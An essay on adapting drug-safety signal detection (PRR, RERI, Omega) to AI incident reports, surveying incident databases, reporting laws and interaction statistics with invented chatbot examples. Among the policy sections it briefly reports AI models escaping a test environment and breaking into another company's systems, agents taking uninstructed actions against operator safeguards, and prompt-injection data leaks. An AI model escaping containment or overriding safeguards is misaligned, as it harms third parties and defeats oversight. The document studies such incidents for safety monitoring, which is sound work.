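Users can describe what happened, what harm followed and what was going on in their lives. Few know the build number, and most would abandon a form with dozens of technical questions. A report button inside the product can attach the technical fields automatically. Complaints made to a regulator or a journalist lack these fields, but the product could show users a short session code to quote, which the regulator could use to request the settings from the company.

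Responsibility is harder to assign when several firms are involved. A business may run a downloaded model on its own computers, where the model's developer can't see what happens. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, therefore argue that reporting should cover the whole supply chain, not just the developer. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, propose a scheme of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, in which the contents specified for mandatory reports would also guide the other two. If all three recorded the same kinds of information, an analyst could put a hospital's report on an app and a patient's complaint about it in the same table.

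Under ICH's rules, the original reporter assigns the roles, and the organisation that sends the report assigns them only if the reporter did not. AI reports need the same rule, because a developer would generally rather blame a customer's tool than its own model. The developer can add its own assessment in a separate field.

Reports filed inside the product will be nearly complete, but many filed elsewhere will lack most of the technical fields. The form must therefore distinguish "off" from "unknown". If an analyst reads every blank as "off", the comparison group will include users who had a feature on but did not say so, which distorts the score for any pair that includes that feature.

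### Privacy

The fields that help detect harmful combinations also make people easier to identify. With 26 builds, 20 languages, eight age bands and 30 sets of tools, there are 124,800 possible combinations, so many reports in a collection of 10,000 would be unique, even without a name. Transcripts make identification easier still, because people tell chatbots about their health, their employers and their relatives. Users also have the most reason to hide the circumstances that matter most for some harms, such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts.

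The search needs only the coded fields, so a company can keep transcripts in a separate store, open only to the staff who investigate individual cases. It can give outside researchers a version of the data with broad age bands and no rare languages. It can also make questions about circumstances optional and offer a few general answers, though this leaves more unknowns.

Bommasani and colleagues note that some reporting systems allow anonymous or confidential reports to encourage reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats the reporter's anonymity as one of seven basic design decisions. Confidential reports seem better than anonymous ones for finding harmful combinations, because staff who know how to reach a reporter can ask for missing details and recognise a second report of the same case. Recognising duplicates matters because three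 reports may be enough for a signal.

### What existing AI incident databases contain

The two best-known public collections draw mainly on the news. The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, had numbered its incidents up to 1828 by mid-November 2026. Anyone can submit an incident, and people review each one before adding it. The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation with mostly wealthy members, is much larger, with about 17,991 entries at the end of September 2026. Software gathers and labels its news articles. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's format for future reports.

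Set against the eight fields, the monitor and the framework compare as follows:

| Field | OECD reporting framework | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Optional free text | No field |
| System prompt version | No field | No field |
| Features on | No field | No field |
| Tools connected | Optional note on interaction between AI systems | No field |
| Conversation length | No field | No field |
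| User's circumstances | Broad groups, such as children or workers | Broad groups |
| Outcome | Severity and seven types of harm, plus "other" | Severity and type of harm |
| Other exposures not suspected | No field | No field |

The framework has 29 criteria, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, the severity of harm, and the type of harm. The date is optional, although it would be the only clue to the system's version if the reporter omitted the version too. The types of harm are also too broad to serve as outcomes. For example, a chatbot encouraging a delusion and a chatbot insulting someone could both be classified as "psychological".

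These gaps follow from how Perset and colleagues chose the criteria. They collected 88 from four existing resources, kept the ten that appeared in at least three of them, and added 19 to fill gaps. The resources were the two incident collections, a scheme for classifying AI systems, and a portal for product recalls, and none was a format for reporting suspected drug reactions. The framework does have an optional field for the steps that reproduce an incident, where a careful reporter could describe the settings. Authorities may also add criteria or make more of them mandatory, so a country that adopted the framework could add the missing fields and remain compatible.

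### Why collections of news stories cannot support these statistics

The news collections would still be unsuitable for disproportionality analysis even if they had better fields. Each entry covers one news story, which may involve a single death, thousands of users or no harm at all, whereas a drug report covers one patient. On one day in September 2026, the OECD monitor's entries included a forecast that AI would force 11 million American workers to change occupation, an analyst's warning that a shopping assistant from Meta threatened Apple's revenue, and the risk warnings in Anthropic's share prospectus. The monitor labels such items hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm.

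Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor gave 77 full matches for the United States in 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general. The AI Incident Database gave 12 matches for the same year, of which six were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were composite accounts. Two of the composite accounts raised the estimated number of harmful conversations from a handful to between 10,014 and 110,025. Extrapolating from OpenAI's published figures, the researchers estimated that American users had about 4 million such conversations that year. The estimate is rough, but it is large enough to show that the news covers a minute share of them.

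A low share would be tolerable if journalists and editors picked stories more or less evenly, but they don't. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them, going by their titles, concern Kosovo. The database's own groupings put 14 of those 15 under political influence operations, compared with 11 of the other 133 incidents. The proportional reporting ratio is therefore

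PRR = (14 / 15) ÷ (11 / 133) = 11.3

That is higher than terfenadine's ratio for ventricular fibrillation. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) attributes this to a search through local coverage for earlier cases, prompted by reports about Kosovo's election. Atherton warns against taking such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

The collections are still worth reading. A well-researched incident could expose a dangerous combination in an AI product, much as case reports did for terfenadine, and the collections can show that a type of harm exists. But an analyst can't use them to determine whether that harm is unusually common with a particular pair of features.

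### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a system closer to the one for medicines. They first published the idea in 2025 and revised it in June 2026. Their complaint about the incident databases is that each entry concerns a news event that involves some AI system or other, so all anyone can do with the entries is tabulate them by type and severity. Reports in their scheme all concern one system, such as ChatGPT or a hospital's transcription software, and come from the people it affects. The scheme has three components:

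1. Individual reporting. People describe specific experiences with the system.
2. Aggregation for evaluation. The organisation in charge combines the reports over time to build up a detailed picture of how the system behaves.
3. Evaluation-conditional action. Certain patterns in the reports lead that organisation to do something, such as restore an earlier version or open an investigation.

The American system for vaccine reactions, VAERS, already has all three, and one of its best-known findings was a combination. Early in the Covid-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, among vaccinated patients. Later analysis of the VAERS reports suggested that the added risk was confined to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that a search broken down by demographic group would have confirmed this sooner, and some of them have developed a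 sequential test for such a search. Both analyses require a form that records age and sex.

Dai and colleagues contrast VAERS with the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from the complaints collectively. Academics who analysed the complaints together found troubling patterns. An AI company's support desk could easily handle reports the same way as the bureau, closing thousands of tickets one at a time without anyone comparing them.

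Who runs the system affects which combinations it can find. A developer knows when it changed each feature and can fix what it finds, but it may ignore or conceal the results. A charity or government agency can apply outside pressure, but it knows little beyond what the reports contain, and charities often run out of money. A hospital that uses an AI product doesn't control the software, but it can change how its staff use it and press the supplier for improvements. For combinations, the most promising arrangement may be an outside organisation with a right to see the developer's register of builds.

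Dai and colleagues acknowledge that many people won't know they can file a voluntary report, that some groups report more readily than others, and that organised campaigns could flood the system. Drug safety surveillance has faced the first two problems for decades. The third is a greater threat for AI products, whose users can coordinate online within hours.

The proposal also leaves the contents of a report fairly open. In a speculative example for ChatGPT, the report consists of a transcript and the user's comments. A transcript would show how long the conversation was and what the user typed, but not necessarily the system prompt, the features that were on or the experiments the user was part of, so those would still have to come from the product. Dai and colleagues know of no such reporting scheme in mainstream use for an AI system, so nobody has tested how many useful reports one would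 attract.

### What the law requires at the end of 2026

Reporting laws could in principle supply what volunteers do not, but they concentrate on severe events. These are the main duties, as Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, and Mengesha and colleagues describe them:

| Law | Who reports | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incidents", such as death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious damage to property | Without undue delay |
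| California, SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents", which cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Frontier developers | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours |

Article 73 of the EU Act sets a separate duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*. New York's law defines frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang object that this definition overlooks what an agent can do with its tools and where people use it. A search for combinations needs data on both of these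 exposures.

Fischer and Presta conclude that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report AI incidents. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), a White House task force said in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put an official in charge of designing a process. Three federal agencies published voluntary practices the same month. These define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's safeguards. The definition excludes incidents caused primarily by actions that an attacker directs, for instance through planted instructions, so it would not cover the typical data leak from an AI assistant. Hoefer adds that the practices provide for sharing near misses and call for tamper-resistant logs,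 which would help establish what was present when something went wrong.

A dispute from July 2026 shows how high the reporting thresholds are. During an internal security test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI reports that, according to Californian officials, the incident did not reach the state's threshold. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but experts disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable, while Fischer and Presta consider this unclear because nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. If a break-in at another company is a borderline case, a programming assistant that loses its reasoning after an idle hour falls far below the threshold.

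Even a much busier regime that covered only severe incidents would collect too few reports to reveal harmful combinations. Suppose a regulator receives 200 reports of severe incidents a year. Each of two features appears in 10% of them, independently of the other, and 5% of the reports name a particular outcome. About two reports a year would involve both features, and the expected count of reports with both features and the outcome would be 0.1. If the two features together made the outcome five times as common, the regulator would receive one such report every two years and would wait six years for three, by which time the product would have changed substantially. With 20,000 reports of every severity and the same percentages, the expected count would be 10, and the regulator would receive about 50 such reports in the first year.

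Lower thresholds would help, and GovAI recommends that mandatory regimes include near misses. Access to reports is another obstacle. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports under the EU Act go to different authorities, which have no duty to pool or publish them, and that the California and New York laws don't require public disclosure either.

The EU's monitoring rules give providers more freedom to use these methods than its incident rules do. Article 72 of the Act, which covers high-risk systems, and a code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models both call for providers to collect and analyse data on their products in use. According to Mengesha and colleagues, neither specifies a method of analysis. As part of its monitoring plan, a provider could therefore collect minor complaints along with serious ones, attach the technical fields automatically, and search the results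 for combinations.

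## Deciding what counts as an interaction

To calculate the expected count for a pair of exposures, an analyst has to decide how their risks combine when the two don't interact. The two main statistical rules are to add the risks or to multiply them, and the same data can show an interaction under one rule and none under the other.

### Adding risks and multiplying them

Write p₀₀ for the risk of harm with neither exposure, p₁₀ for the risk with A only, p₀₁ for the risk with B only and p₁₁ for the risk with both. The additive rule starts from the background risk and adds the extra risk from each exposure:

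Additive prediction = p₀₀ + (p₁₀ − p₀₀) + (p₀₁ − p₀₀) = p₁₀ + p₀₁ − p₀₀

The multiplicative rule starts from the background risk and multiplies it by each exposure's risk ratio, which is the risk with that exposure divided by the background risk:

Multiplicative prediction = p₀₀ × (p₁₀ / p₀₀) × (p₀₁ / p₀₀) = p₁₀ × p₀₁ / p₀₀

If the actual risk with both exposures is higher than the prediction, there is a positive interaction on that scale.

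Suppose the rate of harm per 10,000 users is 1 with two AI features both off, 4 with only feature A on, 5 with only feature B on, and 12 with both on.

| Rule | Predicted with both | Actual | Positive interaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 4 + 5 − 1 = 8 | 12 | Yes |
| Multiplicative | 4 × 5 / 1 = 20 | 12 | No |

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) cites a study in which the risk of lung cancer was 11 in 10,000 for people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, 67 with asbestos only, 95 with smoking only and 450 with both. The risk with both is about three times the additive prediction of 151, but 22% below the multiplicative prediction of 579.

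The gap between the two predictions equals the background risk times (risk ratio of A − 1) times (risk ratio of B − 1). For the two AI features, that is 1 × 3 × 4 = 12, the difference between 20 and 8. If both exposures raise the risk, the gap is positive, so the multiplicative prediction is always higher. If both have any effect, the gap isn't zero, so the actual risk can't match both predictions and there must be an interaction on at least one scale. VanderWeele and Knol therefore consider it uninformative to say that two exposures interact without naming the scale.

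### What speaks for each scale

The additive scale shows where an intervention would prevent the most harm. Switching off feature B prevents 4 cases per 10,000 users without feature A (from 5 to 1) and 8 per 10,000 users with A (from 12 to 4). But B multiplies the risk by 5 in users without A and only by 3 in users with A, so a company that set priorities by risk ratio would first protect the group where it prevents fewer cases. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity* (Thompson and Zhao, 2020) quotes the STROBE statement, a set of guidelines for reporting observational studies, which described a consensus for using the additive scale in public health and clinical decisions.

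Spontaneous reports have no denominator, so they can't show how many cases switching off a feature would prevent. They can still suggest whether an additive interaction is positive. Dividing the additive comparison by the background risk leaves only risk ratios, and gives a quantity called the relative excess risk due to interaction, or RERI:

RERI = RR₁₁ − RR₁₀ − RR₀₁ + 1

For the two features, RERI is 12 − 4 − 5 + 1 = 4. Any value above 0 means a positive additive interaction. An analyst can use reporting odds ratios in this formula if they reasonably approximate risk ratios.

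The main argument for the multiplicative scale is convenience. Logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, works with odds ratios, and its standard output includes a multiplicative interaction term. It also lets an analyst adjust for factors such as age without the fitting problems that additive models often have. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) suggest that the scale may also be popular because case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't, have historically been common. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals, in which 61% of the studies assessed interaction but only one study reported an additive measure.

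The argument for multiplying is better when one exposure is a safeguard. Suppose 10 in 10,000 users normally come to harm, 40 with a new feature on, and 5 with a content filter on. With both on, the additive prediction is 35 and the multiplicative one is 20. If 30 are actually harmed, the filter removes only a quarter of the harm when the feature is on, compared with half when it is off. A developer would want to know this, and only the multiplicative rule flags it. VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both scales, which seems right for AI products, where safeguards are common.

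### Eight drug pairs

Thakrar, Grundschober and Doessegger (2007), in *Detecting signals of drug–drug interactions in a spontaneous reports database*, tried both rules on the FDA's reports. They chose four pairs of drugs that were known to interact and four for which there was no evidence of an interaction. Having no risks to work with, they used the share of each drug's reported events that were the outcome of interest. Their raw counts give these expected numbers:

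| Pair and outcome | Observed | Expected, additive | Expected, multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known to interact** | | | |
| Simvastatin and ciclosporin, muscle disease | 25 | 6.4 | 16.9 |
| Methotrexate and diclofenac, bone marrow depression | 27 | 9.7 | 15.1 |
| Ketoconazole and terfenadine, torsades de pointes | 7 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Cisapride and erythromycin, torsades de pointes | 16 | 6.3 | 50.7 |
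| **Not known to interact** | | | |
| Methotrexate and rofecoxib, bone marrow depression | 2 | 12.2 | 6.0 |
| Fluvastatin and ciclosporin, muscle disease | 1 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Cisapride and azithromycin, torsades de pointes | 2 | 5.7 | 18.0 |
| Fexofenadine and ketoconazole, torsades de pointes | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

On the additive scale, all four known interactions were positive and statistically significant. On the multiplicative scale, methotrexate with diclofenac was significant, simvastatin with ciclosporin was borderline (P = 0.089), and ketoconazole with terfenadine was positive but could easily have been chance (P = 0.27). Neither scale produced a false alarm on the other four pairs.

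On the multiplicative scale, the interaction between cisapride, a heartburn drug, and erythromycin, an antibiotic, was significantly negative, as if taking them together were safer than expected. Yet torsades made up 22 of every 1,000 events reported for the pair, against 6.2 for cisapride without erythromycin and 2.7 for erythromycin without cisapride. Thakrar and colleagues suggest that there may have been too few reports on the pair, but that would more easily explain a nonsignificant result than a significantly negative one. The more likely reason is that each drug's share of torsades was already far above the background, about 26 times for cisapride and 11 times for erythromycin, so the multiplicative rule predicted a share 289 times the background for the pair. The rule is therefore least useful for pairs in which both exposures already look dangerous.

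Eight pairs are too few to support firm conclusions, and some of them barely test the rules. Fexofenadine and ketoconazole, for example, had an expected count of 0.1, so they would almost certainly have had no cases whether or not they were safe together. Noguchi and colleagues describe a larger comparison, in which the additive model detected 96% of the positive pairs and the multiplicative model 65%. But a pair counted as positive if another statistical method had flagged it in report data, so the comparison mainly shows how far the methods agree.

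Kontsioti, Maskell and Pirmohamed (2023) ran a harder test in *Exploring the impact of design criteria for reference sets on performance evaluation*. They assembled 4,455 known interactions and 4,544 control pairs, and compared three methods on a matched subset. They measured how often each method would score a random known interaction above a random control, so guessing would give 0.50. Thakrar and colleagues' additive measure scored 0.46. Omega, the shrunken ratio of observed to expected reports, scored 0.60, which is better than guessing but still poor.

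Omega's expected count also comes from a version of the additive rule, so this isn't evidence against adding risks. Thakrar and colleagues' measure subtracts the predicted share of reports from the observed share, so an extra 1% of reports counts the same for a common complaint like nausea as for a rare one like torsades. Omega divides the observed count by the expected count and shrinks the result when there are few cases. The additive rule seems a sensible basis for the expected count, but the raw difference is a poor way to rank pairs.

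Some recent studies require several measures to agree instead of choosing one. *Assessing the risk of adverse drug events from combining aromatase inhibitors* (2026) counts a signal only if it passes four measures, including both an additive and a multiplicative one. *Adverse Event Reporting Patterns Associated with Concomitant Use of 5-HT3 and NK-1* (2026) requires five, and rightly warns that agreement among them isn't independent confirmation, since all five use the same table of counts. Such a rule can't be more sensitive than its strictest measure, and it would have rejected cisapride with erythromycin.

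### When only the combination does harm

In the pure case, neither exposure does any harm without the other. Both p₁₀ and p₀₁ then equal the background risk, and the two rules make the same prediction:

Additive: p₀₀ + p₀₀ − p₀₀ = p₀₀

Multiplicative: p₀₀ × p₀₀ / p₀₀ = p₀₀

The choice of scale makes no difference to the expected count if even one of the exposures is harmless alone, because both rules then predict the same number. Ketoconazole roughly meets this condition in the VigiBase reports, where both rules predict about 0.3 cases of ventricular fibrillation for its combination with terfenadine.

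The statistical tests can still differ when there are few reports. *A simulation-based comparison of drug-drug interaction signal detection methods* (Jung and Jung, 2024) simulated a pure interaction that made the outcome five times as common. With about six cases among patients taking both drugs, the multiplicative test detected the interaction in 76% of simulations and the additive test in 49%. Some of that advantage came from a looser standard, since with no interaction and a similar number of cases, the multiplicative test gave a false alarm in 5.5% of simulations and the additive test in 2.0%. With about 50 cases, both tests detected the interaction in every simulation.

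The pure case is also the one that screening single exposures is most likely to miss. Take an invented collection of 99,000 reports on an AI product:

| Features on | All reports | Reports of the outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80,000 | 400 | 0.5% |
| A only | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| B only | 8,000 | 40 | 0.5% |
| Both | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% |

The outcome is six times as common in reports with both features as in any other row. Someone screening feature A alone would merge the rows and compare all reports with A to all reports without it:

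PRR for A = (80 / 11,000) ÷ (440 / 88,000) = 1.45

PRR for B = (70 / 9,000) ÷ (450 / 90,000) = 1.56

PRR for the pair = (30 / 1,000) ÷ (490 / 98,000) = 6.0

Both features fall below the usual threshold of 2, so nobody would investigate either. The 30 cases are in plain sight, but 10,000 harmless reports on A without B dilute them. In the pure case, the ratio for a single feature works out as

PRR for A = 1 + (share of A's reports that also involve B) × (PRR for the pair − 1)

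One in 11 of the reports on A also involves B, so A's overall ratio is 1 + 5/11 = 1.45. With that overlap, the pair's ratio would have to reach 12 before A's overall ratio reached 2. If only 1% of A's reports involved B, the pair's ratio would have to reach 101.

A looser threshold would flag both features but suggest the wrong cause. Some analysts flag any exposure whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely above 1. The interval runs from 1.15 to 1.84 for A and from 1.21 to 2.00 for B, so they would flag A and B as two separate problems. An engineer who then tested A with B switched off would find nothing wrong and might close the case. A cautious company might instead withdraw A from everyone, although ten of every 11 reports on A come from users who didn't have B on, and those reports show no excess of the outcome. The interval for the pair is much higher, from 4.2 to 8.6, but analysts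 can calculate it only by counting reports on the pair separately.

### Harm that requires both exposures

Both scales compare whole groups, but a developer may want to know whether some individual users would have escaped harm if either feature had been off.

The usual approach comes from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, who proposed in 1976 that a disease can arise through several mechanisms, each with several component causes. *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy* describes such a mechanism as a "causal pie", which is a sufficient cause when every slice is present. Willison's data leak is a pie with three slices: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Two exposures interact in this sense if they are slices of the same pie.

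Nobody can see the pies in a table of risks, but sometimes the numbers leave no other explanation. VanderWeele (2012), in *Assessing Mechanistic Interaction Between Coinfecting Pathogens for Diarrheal Disease*, sets out a test that amounts to careful counting. In the example with two AI features, 12 in 10,000 users come to harm with both on. At most 4 of them would also have come to harm with only A, and at most 5 with only B. That accounts for no more than 9, so at least 3 needed both. In general, there must be such people if

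p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ > 0

This is stricter than the ordinary additive test, which adds p₀₀ back, lowering the threshold from 9 to 8. The lower threshold is enough only if neither exposure prevents the harm in anyone. In that case, the 1 user in 10,000 who would be harmed regardless of exposure is counted in both the 4 and the 5, so one of those counts should be subtracted. VanderWeele and Knol find that assumption plausible for smoking and lung cancer but not for alcohol and stroke, since alcohol may protect some people. It would often be doubtful for AI features. For example, stored memories might lead a chatbot to flatter one user but alert it to another's earlier distress.

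A still stricter version also subtracts p₀₀, giving 12 − 4 − 5 − 1 = 2. This means at least 2 users in 10,000 are harmed when both features are on but not when either or both are off. The ordinary additive test requires an RERI above 0, the stricter test above 1 and the strictest above 2. The example's RERI of 4 passes all three, even though there is no positive interaction under the multiplicative rule. A developer who relied only on that rule would have missed users harmed by the two features together but by neither alone.

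VanderWeele applied the tests to a study of intestinal infections in Ecuador. Compared with people who had neither infection, the risk of diarrhoea was 2.63 times as high with rotavirus alone, 1.13 times with the parasite *Giardia* alone and 10.72 times with both. RERI was 7.96, with a 95% interval from 3.13 to 18.92, so even the lower limit passes the strictest test. For *Giardia* with certain bacteria, RERI was 1.25, but the interval ran from −1.48 to 3.13, so the result is inconclusive. When a combination fails the test, some people may still be harmed only if they have both exposures, but the data can't prove it.

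Cisapride and erythromycin pass the test easily if we use reported shares in place of risks. Of every 1,000 events reported for the pair, 22 were torsades, and the two drugs' separate shares account for at most 9. This is weaker evidence than VanderWeele's, because the test assumes that the figures are real risks and that no third factor, such as an underlying illness, produces the pattern. If doctors were more likely to report torsades in patients who took both drugs, the pair could pass even if no patient needed both drugs to develop torsades.

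Passing the strict test also doesn't show that the exposures act on each other. VanderWeele and Knol illustrate this with a cancer that develops in two independent stages, and a chatbot with a safety filter works the same way. Suppose the chatbot writes a dangerous answer in 1% of conversations and the filter misses 1% of those answers, so 100 in a million conversations end with a dangerous answer reaching the user. One update doubles the rate of dangerous answers, and another makes the filter miss 5% of them. Separately, the updates raise the figure to 200 and 500, and together they raise it to 1,000. Under the strict test, 1,000 − 200 − 500 = 300, so at least 300 failures in a million conversations needed both updates. But neither update changed what the other did, and multiplying their separate effects (2 × 5) correctly predicts the tenfold increase. An engineer looking for a conflict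 between the updates would find none, although reverting either would prevent those 300 failures.

*General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* (VanderWeele and Richardson, 2012) extends the approach to any number of exposures. A developer can apply the same counting argument to a data leak by comparing the risk with all three abilities to the sum of the risks with each pair. If 10 in 10,000 sessions leaked data with all three abilities and 1 in 10,000 did with each pair, the three pairs would account for at most 3 of the 10 leaks, so at least 7 needed all three abilities. The developer would have to know the risk for every pair and for the full combination, which takes a great many sessions when the harm is rare.

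## Calculating a combination signal

Omega compares the number of reports that name two exposures and an outcome with the number that the additive rule predicts. Norén and colleagues proposed it in 2007. *Verification of the "Upward Variation in the Reporting Odds Ratio Scores"* (Noguchi, Yoshizawa and colleagues, 2021) states that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs VigiBase for the World Health Organization, uses Omega. The calculation needs four pairs of counts and fits in one row of a spreadsheet.

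### Omega on an invented table

Suppose a chatbot company has 99,000 user reports. Two of the chatbot's features are memory, which stores facts about the user between conversations, and a companion persona, in which the chatbot plays a friend or partner. The company wants to know whether the two features together make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot more often than it would expect from their separate effects.

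| Features on | All reports | Reports of dependence | Share | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80,000 | 400 | 0.5% | 400 / 79,600 = 0.005025 |
| Memory only | 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% | 80 / 9,920 = 0.008065 |
| Persona only | 8,000 | 72 | 0.9% | 72 / 7,928 = 0.009082 |
| Both | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% | |

Each feature has a somewhat higher share than the background even without the other, so an interaction need not explain the whole 3%. To find out how much the separate effects explain, the analyst adds the odds for the two features and subtracts the background odds, which would otherwise count twice:

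Predicted odds = 0.008065 + 0.009082 − 0.005025 = 0.01212

The next two steps turn the odds back into a share and the share into a number of reports:

Predicted share = 0.01212 / (1 + 0.01212) = 1.198%

Expected count = 1,000 × 1.198% = 11.98

The observed count is 30. Omega is the logarithm to base 2 of the observed count divided by the expected count, after adding 0.5 to each as shrinkage:

Ω = log₂((30 + 0.5) / (11.98 + 0.5)) = 1.29

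An Omega of 1.29 means about 2.4 times as many reports as expected. The last step allows for chance by calculating the lower end of a 95% interval:

Lower limit = 1.29 − 1.96 / (ln 2 × √30) = 0.77

A lower limit above 0 is a signal. Here the lower limit is 0.77, which corresponds to 1.7 times the expected count, so the pair is well above the threshold. With the same expected count, a signal would have required at least 20 reports. The amount of data matters as well as the share. If the company had only 100 reports with both features on, and three of them named dependence, the share would still be 3% but the lower limit would be −0.59.

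Norén and colleagues add odds rather than shares because a row's total includes the reports of the outcome itself. If a feature makes dependence more common, it increases both the numerator and the denominator of the share. The denominator of the odds contains only the other complaints, so the odds rise in proportion to the risk of dependence. For a rare outcome, the choice makes almost no difference, and adding the shares in the table would give an expected count of 12.0. For a common outcome, the difference can be large. If 10% of reports with neither feature named the outcome, 40% with one feature and 50% with the other, adding shares would predict 80% for the pair, and adding odds would predict 61%. Some AI outcomes, such as wrong answers, might be that common.

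Norén and colleagues advise against showing reviewers Omega by itself. An engineer can judge the finding more easily from "3.0% observed, 1.2% expected, 30 reports" than from an Omega of 1.29.

### Signals from only two reports

The formula for the lower limit is an approximation that works well for large counts. Norén and colleagues' more exact method treats the true ratio of observed to expected reports as an unknown with a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell-like curve that never goes below zero. Its shape parameter is the observed count plus 0.5, and its rate parameter is the expected count plus 0.5. The lower limit is the base-2 logarithm of the curve's 2.5th percentile, which most spreadsheets can calculate.

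For the chatbot, the exact limit is 0.73 instead of 0.77. For the five VigiBase reports of ventricular fibrillation with terfenadine and ketoconazole, Norén and colleagues' exact limit is 1.33, while the shortcut gives 1.59. With two reports and an expected count close to zero, the exact limit is −0.27, which isn't a signal, but the shortcut gives 0.32, which is. The shortcut therefore flags the very small groups of reports that the shrinkage of 0.5 was meant to exclude.

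In practice, the shortcut does flag drug pairs with only two reports. Noguchi, Yoshizawa and colleagues used it on 3,924 pairs in Japanese reports of Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction, and Omega flagged 712 of them. Noguchi, Aoyama and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Detection Criteria for Detecting Drug-Drug Interaction Signals*, had tested the same pairs, and their counts include 557 Omega signals with at least three reports. The shortcut can't flag a pair with only one report, so the other 155 signals, more than a fifth, must have had two each. Anyone who uses the shortcut should also require at least three reports.

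### Two assumptions that matter for AI

Omega ignores any protective effect of a single exposure. If the odds with one exposure are below the background, Norén and colleagues replace them with the background odds, because an apparent benefit may be due to chance in small numbers. This is reasonable for most drugs but awkward for an AI safeguard. The content filter, for example, normally halves a harm but prevents only 10 of the 40 cases that would occur with a new feature on. Omega's expected count for the pair is 40, as if there were no filter, so the observed 30 looks better than expected. A team that wants to know whether its safeguards still work needs a multiplicative measure as well.

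The calculation also assumes that the two features don't change the risk of other complaints. Suppose memory and the persona together double every other kind of complaint. The same users would then send 30 reports of dependence and 1,940 other complaints instead of 970. The expected count would rise to 23.6 and the lower limit would fall to −0.18, so the signal would disappear even though just as many people had become dependent. Norén and colleagues propose comparing the outcome with a narrower group of complaints that the exposures are unlikely to affect. For a chatbot, these might be complaints about billing. Someone has to choose that group for each pair, so the method is better suited to checking a pair that already looks suspicious than to an automatic search.

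### Other measures on the same table

Several other measures also flag the chatbot's pair of features:

| Measure | What "no interaction" would look like | Result | Signal if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, lower limit | 12.0 reports | 0.77 | above 0 |
| Corrected chi-square | 12.0 reports | 5.06 | above 2 |
| Product term in logistic regression | 14.4 reports | 2.12 (95% interval 1.29 to 3.48) | interval above 1 |
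| Combination risk ratio | The larger of the two single-feature ratios | 2.5 | above 2 |
| Concomitant signal score | The upper limit of that ratio | 1.4 | above 1 |

The corrected chi-square measure uses the same expected count as Omega. It subtracts the expected count from the observed one, takes off another 0.5 as a correction for small numbers, and divides by the square root of the expected count, which is roughly how much the count would vary by chance:

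χ = (30 − 11.98 − 0.5) / √11.98 = 5.06

Gosho, Maruo and colleagues proposed the chi-square statistic in *Utilization of chi-square statistics for screening adverse drug-drug interactions* (2017) to find interactions from fewer reports. It does this partly by being less cautious, since a single report counts as a signal if the expected count is below about 0.05. With larger numbers it behaves much like Omega. For the chatbot, both need 20 reports to produce a signal.

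Logistic regression uses the multiplicative rule, which predicts 0.8% × 0.9% / 0.5% = 1.44%, or 14.4 reports. The model is

log(odds) = β₀ + β₁ × memory + β₂ × persona + β₃ × memory × persona

where each feature is 1 if it was on and 0 if it was off. The last term is the product term, which is 1 only when both features were on. Raising *e* to the power β₃ gives 2.12, so the odds for the pair are about twice what multiplying the separate effects predicts. The main advantage of regression is that an analyst can add terms for age, sex or a third feature, which none of the simpler measures can take into account. Ordinary regression struggles with thousands of exposures at once, but Noguchi and colleagues describe Bayesian versions that can handle them.

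Regression can also fail when one row has no cases. In Dutch reports on oral contraceptives and itraconazole, an antifungal drug, 10 of the 23 reports that listed both drugs also listed delayed bleeding. None of the 16 reports on itraconazole without a contraceptive did, so the estimated interaction is infinite. Omega is finite (4.03 after shrinkage, 6.15 before), so an analyst can still rank the combination.

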